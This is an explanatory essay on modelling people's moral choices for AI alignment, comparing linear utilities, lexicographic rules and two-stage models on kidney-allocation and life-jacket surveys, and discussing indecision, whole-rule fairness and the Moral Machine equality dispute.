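Suppose a participant gives a weight of 2 to having any dependents and doesn't care how many there are. The researcher records the number of dependents and asks the participant equally often to choose between patients with one dependent and none, two and one, and two and none. Fitting a logistic model with a linear utility to these choices gives a weight of 0.90 per dependent.

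| Dependents of the two patients | Participant chooses the patient with more | Linear fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 88% | 71% |
| 2 and 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 and 0 | 88% | 86% |

The fit understates the difference between no dependents and one, and shows a difference between one and two where there is none. If the researcher adds a feature for whether the patient has any dependents, a linear utility reproduces all three shares. Similarly, using the logarithm of life-years can let a linear utility represent someone who values each extra year less than the one before. In both cases the survey already contains the information, and the researcher only has to encode it differently.

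### Deciding on the most important feature first

A *lexicographic rule* compares two options on the most important feature and moves to the next only if they tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second.

Suppose a participant always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more life-years, and considers waiting time only to break ties. The survey uses the life-years and waiting times from the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, so any difference in life-years between two patients is at least five, and any difference in waiting time is at most six years. Any exchange rate between 0 and 0.83 life-years per year of waiting reproduces every answer, because at these rates six years of waiting are worth less than five life-years.

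An unpenalised logistic model fitted by gradient descent would approach the maximum-margin solution, in which each year of waiting is worth 0.625 life-years. It would correctly predict every held-out judgement from this survey. But if one patient would gain one more life-year and the other has waited three years longer, the participant chooses the first patient and the model predicts the second, because three years of waiting add as much to its score as 1.9 life-years. The model is also wrong if one patient would gain five more life-years and the other has waited 14 years longer.

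If the survey had also included patients who had waited 15 years, the fitted rate would have been 0.31. Her rule is the same in both surveys, so the estimate depends on the range of waiting times the researcher happened to use. She has no exchange rate, because no amount of waiting makes up for a lost life-year. A researcher can test for this by offering her a choice between an option with the smallest realistic advantage in the leading feature and one with the largest realistic advantage in the others, and checking whether she still chooses the first.

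Real people often use a looser version. One interview participant called years of life the "number one priority" and looked at dependents only if the two patients were close. Suppose that "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

This person prefers B to A, and C to B, because the life-years are close in both pairs and they then choose by number of dependents. But A and C differ by ten life-years, so they prefer A to C. No model that gives each patient a score can reproduce all three choices, whatever features it uses, because C would have to score both higher and lower than A.

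### The life jacket study

Mohsin, Kang and colleagues tested lexicographic rules directly in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*. They asked 673 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who should get the last life jacket on a plane that is about to crash. Seven features described each passenger: age, gender, health, income, number of dependents, the chance of surviving without the jacket, and how much the jacket would improve that chance. Each participant ranked passengers in 17 scenarios, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons per person.

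For each participant, the researchers searched every possible order of the features, and both directions for each feature, to find the rule that best matched the answers. On average, the best rule matched 79.8% of them. This is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that people may really have lexicographic preferences. There are 645,120 such rules and only 30 answers per participant, so the best rule would also match well over half of the answers if they were chosen by coin flip.

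The results on held-out answers are more informative. A faster method for learning lexicographic rules predicted 62% of them, compared with 64% for logistic regression, 64% for decision trees, and 64% and 65% for two neural networks. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a simple rule does about as well as a complex model. The same results would support a linear utility just as well. The methods also had only about 24 answers to learn from, which was probably too few for any of them to perform at its best.

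Mohsin and colleagues also used the individual models to predict what groups of participants would decide in 29 scenarios with three or four passengers. When they counted only first choices, logistic regression predicted the group's winner 62% of the time and lexicographic rules 52%. Under the Borda count, logistic regression predicted the winner 38% of the time and lexicographic rules 59%. With only 29 scenarios, each percentage has a standard error of about nine points, so neither method is clearly better.

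After making their choices, participants scored the importance of each feature from 0 to 10. These scores agreed only weakly with the order of features in the best-fitting rule (a rank correlation of 0.37). A lexicographic rule built from a participant's own scores matched 65.2% of that person's answers. The researchers infer that it is better to learn priorities from choices than to ask for them. But an order estimated from 30 answers is unreliable, so we can't tell from the low correlation whether the scores or the estimated order is closer to what people believe.

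### A model that edits features before adding them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model with room for many of the rules that the interview participants described. It first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and then combines the edited features to compare the patients. They derive this form from four conditions on a person's choice probabilities:

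- The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- The chance of choosing A over C follows, by some continuous formula, from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
- For any option and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second option that the person would reject in favour of the first with exactly that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

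The first three conditions imply that each option has a score and that the choice probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as in the general noise model at the start. The fourth turns the score into a sum:

u(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₖ(xₖ)

Each h is a function of one feature. It can be a step, a curve that flattens out, or zero everywhere for a feature the person ignores. If every h is a straight line, the utility is linear. Under a weaker version of the fourth condition, each h may also depend on certain other features. For example, life-years could count for less if a patient has dependents.

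Cousins and colleagues stress that these conditions are much weaker than the usual ones, but the conditions still exclude some rules that people use. The model gives every option one score, so it can't produce the cycle between patients A, B and C. It also can't always represent people who count how many features favour each patient, because counting can produce a cycle too. If three patients rate (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three features, the first beats the second on two features, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

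The researchers tested the model on the kidney data of Boerstler and colleagues, using 15 participants from Study One and 40 from Study Two. Removing repeated questions left an average of more than 300 answers per person. They fitted each person's model to 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits. The edited value of a feature could only rise or only fall as the feature increased, and at most one feature could change how the others counted. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules taken from the interviews, with 1,000 comparisons each.

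| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model with a linear utility | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Sum of smooth curves, one per feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model beat the linear one by four points when simulated decision-makers followed such rules. For real people, the gap was zero in one study and one point in the other, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about five points. The two-stage model beat both the linear model and the neural network for every simulated decision-maker except the one who counted features, an exception we might expect from the cycle above.

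The two-stage model is more useful for describing how a person judges than for improving predictions. For one participant in Study One, the linear fit showed that dependents and drinking mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. The two-stage model showed the same, and also that a first dependent counted for much more than a second and that life-years mattered only if a patient had no dependents. Its accuracy for this participant was 78%, compared with 76% for the linear fit.

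The accuracy figures are too close to show which description is right. The simulations are better evidence because the true rule is known. For example, the model correctly found that one decision-maker gave extra credit only after six years of waiting. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that studies with real users are still needed to test whether the explanations are good.

### The case for a linear utility

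On this evidence, a linear utility predicts individual moral choices about as well as any other method tried on the same data. It did better on real participants than four more flexible methods, and quadratic terms improved the kidney predictions only slightly. This is partly due to the design of the surveys. Every feature in Study One took just three values, which left little room for nonlinear effects to show.

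A linear utility also has fewer numbers to estimate. With five possible values for life-years and four for waiting time, a separate score for each value takes seven numbers instead of two. If those scores can also depend on whether a patient has zero, one or two dependents, the number rises to 21. But a linear model doesn't always learn faster. Cousins and colleagues report that their model reached high accuracy with fewer answers than the other models tested, especially for the simulated rules, probably because it was built to match such rules and could not bend a feature in both directions.

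Finally, people can inspect a short list of weights and object to it. A hospital committee can question a large weight on working hours, which is much harder to do with a neural network. One interview participant worried that an AI might not rank priorities as they would, and a list of weights at least lets them check.

A linear utility can represent many of the rules in the interviews if it includes the right features.

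| What the participant does | What to give the linear model |
|---|---|
| Treats dependents as none or some | A yes-or-no feature |
| Values each extra life-year less than the last | The logarithm of life-years |
| Counts life-years only for patients without dependents | Life-years multiplied by a yes-or-no feature |
| Decides on life-years first, then on waiting | Very unequal weights, which work only within a fixed range of values |
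| Ignores differences of five life-years or less | A feature of the pair, such as whether the gap exceeds five years |

The last row drops the assumption that each patient has their own score, as the humans-versus-animals feature did in the Moral Machine study. A researcher who wants one consistent ranking of patients would instead have to accept some errors in modelling such participants.

### Torn or indifferent

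Every kind of model compared above assumes that the participant can reach a decision. The interviews give some reason to doubt this. One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as back-and-forth reasoning, hedging and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs in at least two of the three comparisons. The second figure is probably the better measure of indecision, since anyone who thinks aloud is likely to hedge a little.

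They suggest that one person can hold several priorities that don't reduce to a single score. Their model therefore keeps the evidence for each option apart. Let s₁ be the total weighted evidence for the first option and s₂ the total for the second. The person is

- *indifferent* if s₁ + s₂ is below some threshold, because nothing much is at stake;
- *conflicted* if s₁ + s₂ is large enough but the gap between s₁ and s₂ is small compared with their sum;
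- decided otherwise.

Suppose a participant gives life-years and waiting a weight of 0.5 each, on scales from 0 to 1. In one comparison, the first patient is ahead by 0.8 on life-years and the second by 0.7 on waiting, so the evidence is 0.40 for the first patient and 0.35 for the second. In another, the advantages are only 0.08 and 0.07, so the evidence is 0.040 and 0.035. With both thresholds at 0.25, as in one of the simulations, the participant is conflicted in the first comparison and indifferent in the second. A linear utility model uses only the differences in evidence, 0.05 and 0.005. At the choice precision in the simulations, it predicts that people will choose the first patient 62% of the time in the first comparison and 51% in the second, and it treats both answers as ordinary noisy choices.

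In the simulations where reporting indecision sped up learning, a single "I can't decide" answer worked almost as well as two separate ones, so participants don't need to say whether they are torn or indifferent. The researcher doesn't need to know the thresholds in advance either, because the method learned them along with the weights and lost hardly any speed. Not knowing the shape of the noise slowed learning from forced choices but made almost no difference when participants could report indecision.

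After 25 questions at a medium level of indecision, decisions based on the fitted weights lost 0.03% of the available value if participants could report indecision, 1.2% if they had to choose, and 1.8% if the researcher discarded the undecided answers. Forced choice did best only when participants were undecided about nearly everything, and even then the simulation assumed that they resolved their indecision with exactly the noise specified in the model.

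Flanigan and Si cite experiments by McElfresh and colleagues in which participants often chose an explicit "undecided" answer in kidney-allocation comparisons.

### Concerns about the whole rule

Some moral priorities apply to a decision rule as a whole rather than to any single decision. Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons can miss such priorities completely.

Suppose two kidneys become available, and each can go to a hospital in the north or the south of a city. A participant wants each side to get one, so she gives a value of 1 to either way of splitting the kidneys and 0 to sending both to the same side. A survey asks her where to send the first kidney without mentioning the second. Sending the first north is better by 1 if the second goes south, and worse by 1 if the second goes north. These cancel, so her desire for a fair split gives her no reason to pick either side.

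Now suppose that she also has a slight preference for the north, where her family lives. She gives 90% of the weight to splitting the kidneys fairly and 10% to the share that goes north. She therefore values splitting the kidneys at 0.95, sending both north at 0.10 and sending both south at 0. But the survey covers one kidney at a time, so only her preference for the north affects her answers, and she chooses north every time. The fitted model then sends both kidneys north, which she values almost as little as the worst outcome.

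Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is perfectly balanced in this way, removing it changes, at most, how consistent a person's choices look. Unlimited answers or a better method of fitting the model would not reveal the priority, even to a researcher who suspected it existed.

If the regions are not evenly balanced, the fit can turn this priority into a preference for one region. Suppose 55% of patients live in the north, and the participant wants 55% of kidneys to go there. With two kidneys, sending both south misses her target by more than sending both north. She cares slightly more about avoiding the larger miss, so she leans north when asked about each kidney alone. The fit again sends every kidney north, although an even split would be far closer to what she wants.

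Equal treatment works similarly. If a woman would gain 20 years of life and a man would gain 10, someone who believes in equal treatment wants the rule to favour the same medical profile when the patients' sexes are swapped. Any single answer is compatible with this principle, which requires the two answers to match.

These results assume that people answering one question give equal consideration to everything the rule might do in other cases. Real participants may instead imagine what hospitals usually do, or remember their last answer and choose differently to balance it. Someone who sends one kidney north and the next south would appear inconsistent under a linear model, and Flanigan and Si suggest that some of the inconsistency in moral surveys may arise this way.

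Asking people to compare larger options, such as the entire allocation systems in the heart transplant study, can solve the problem, but adding more features of the two patients would not. If each option is a whole policy, its distance from a 55% share is a feature that a linear utility can weight.

### Offering equal treatment as an answer

The largest dispute over forced choice concerns Moral Machine. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 40 million decisions, which suggested that people want cars to favour women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the format created this apparent preference for inequality, because participants had to choose one side and could not say that the car should treat both alike. When Bigman and Gray offered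 equal treatment as an option in several studies, many people chose it. The science magazine Cosmos reports in *How morally egalitarian are we?* that they also argue the Moral Machine conclusion contradicts a well-documented preference for equal treatment, a principle also found in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Forced choices could mislead. Suppose 90% of a community thinks that sex should make no difference and flips a coin if forced to choose between a man and a woman, while the other 10% always spares the woman. Together they spare the woman 55% of the time, and a pooled logistic fit gives being female a weight of 0.20. A program that always spares the side with the higher score would then spare the woman whenever nothing else differs, against the wishes of 90% of the community.

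Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that Bigman and Gray worded the equality option too attractively. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less favourable wording, equality answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The reply also describes an unpublished part of Moral Machine that avoided the loaded wording. In that part, visitors who had made their 13 decisions could choose to set a slider for each of the nine dimensions the experiment varied.

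Both sides have a point. A forced choice can't show whether a person sees their preference as a moral demand or only as a way to break a tie. But the share of people who want equality also depends on how the question is worded, since a change in wording lowered it by up to 27 points.

It is also unclear what people who choose equality want. Paulo and Bigman note that "equal" treatment can mean different things, and they propose the concept of impartiality instead. A car that has to hit somebody could choose at random, or it could ignore sex and wealth but still count how many people are on each side. The two policies differ sharply when the choice is between one person and five. A linear utility can express the second policy by putting a weight on the number of people and zero weight on sex and wealth, but participants would need a way to tell the researcher that they want those zeros.
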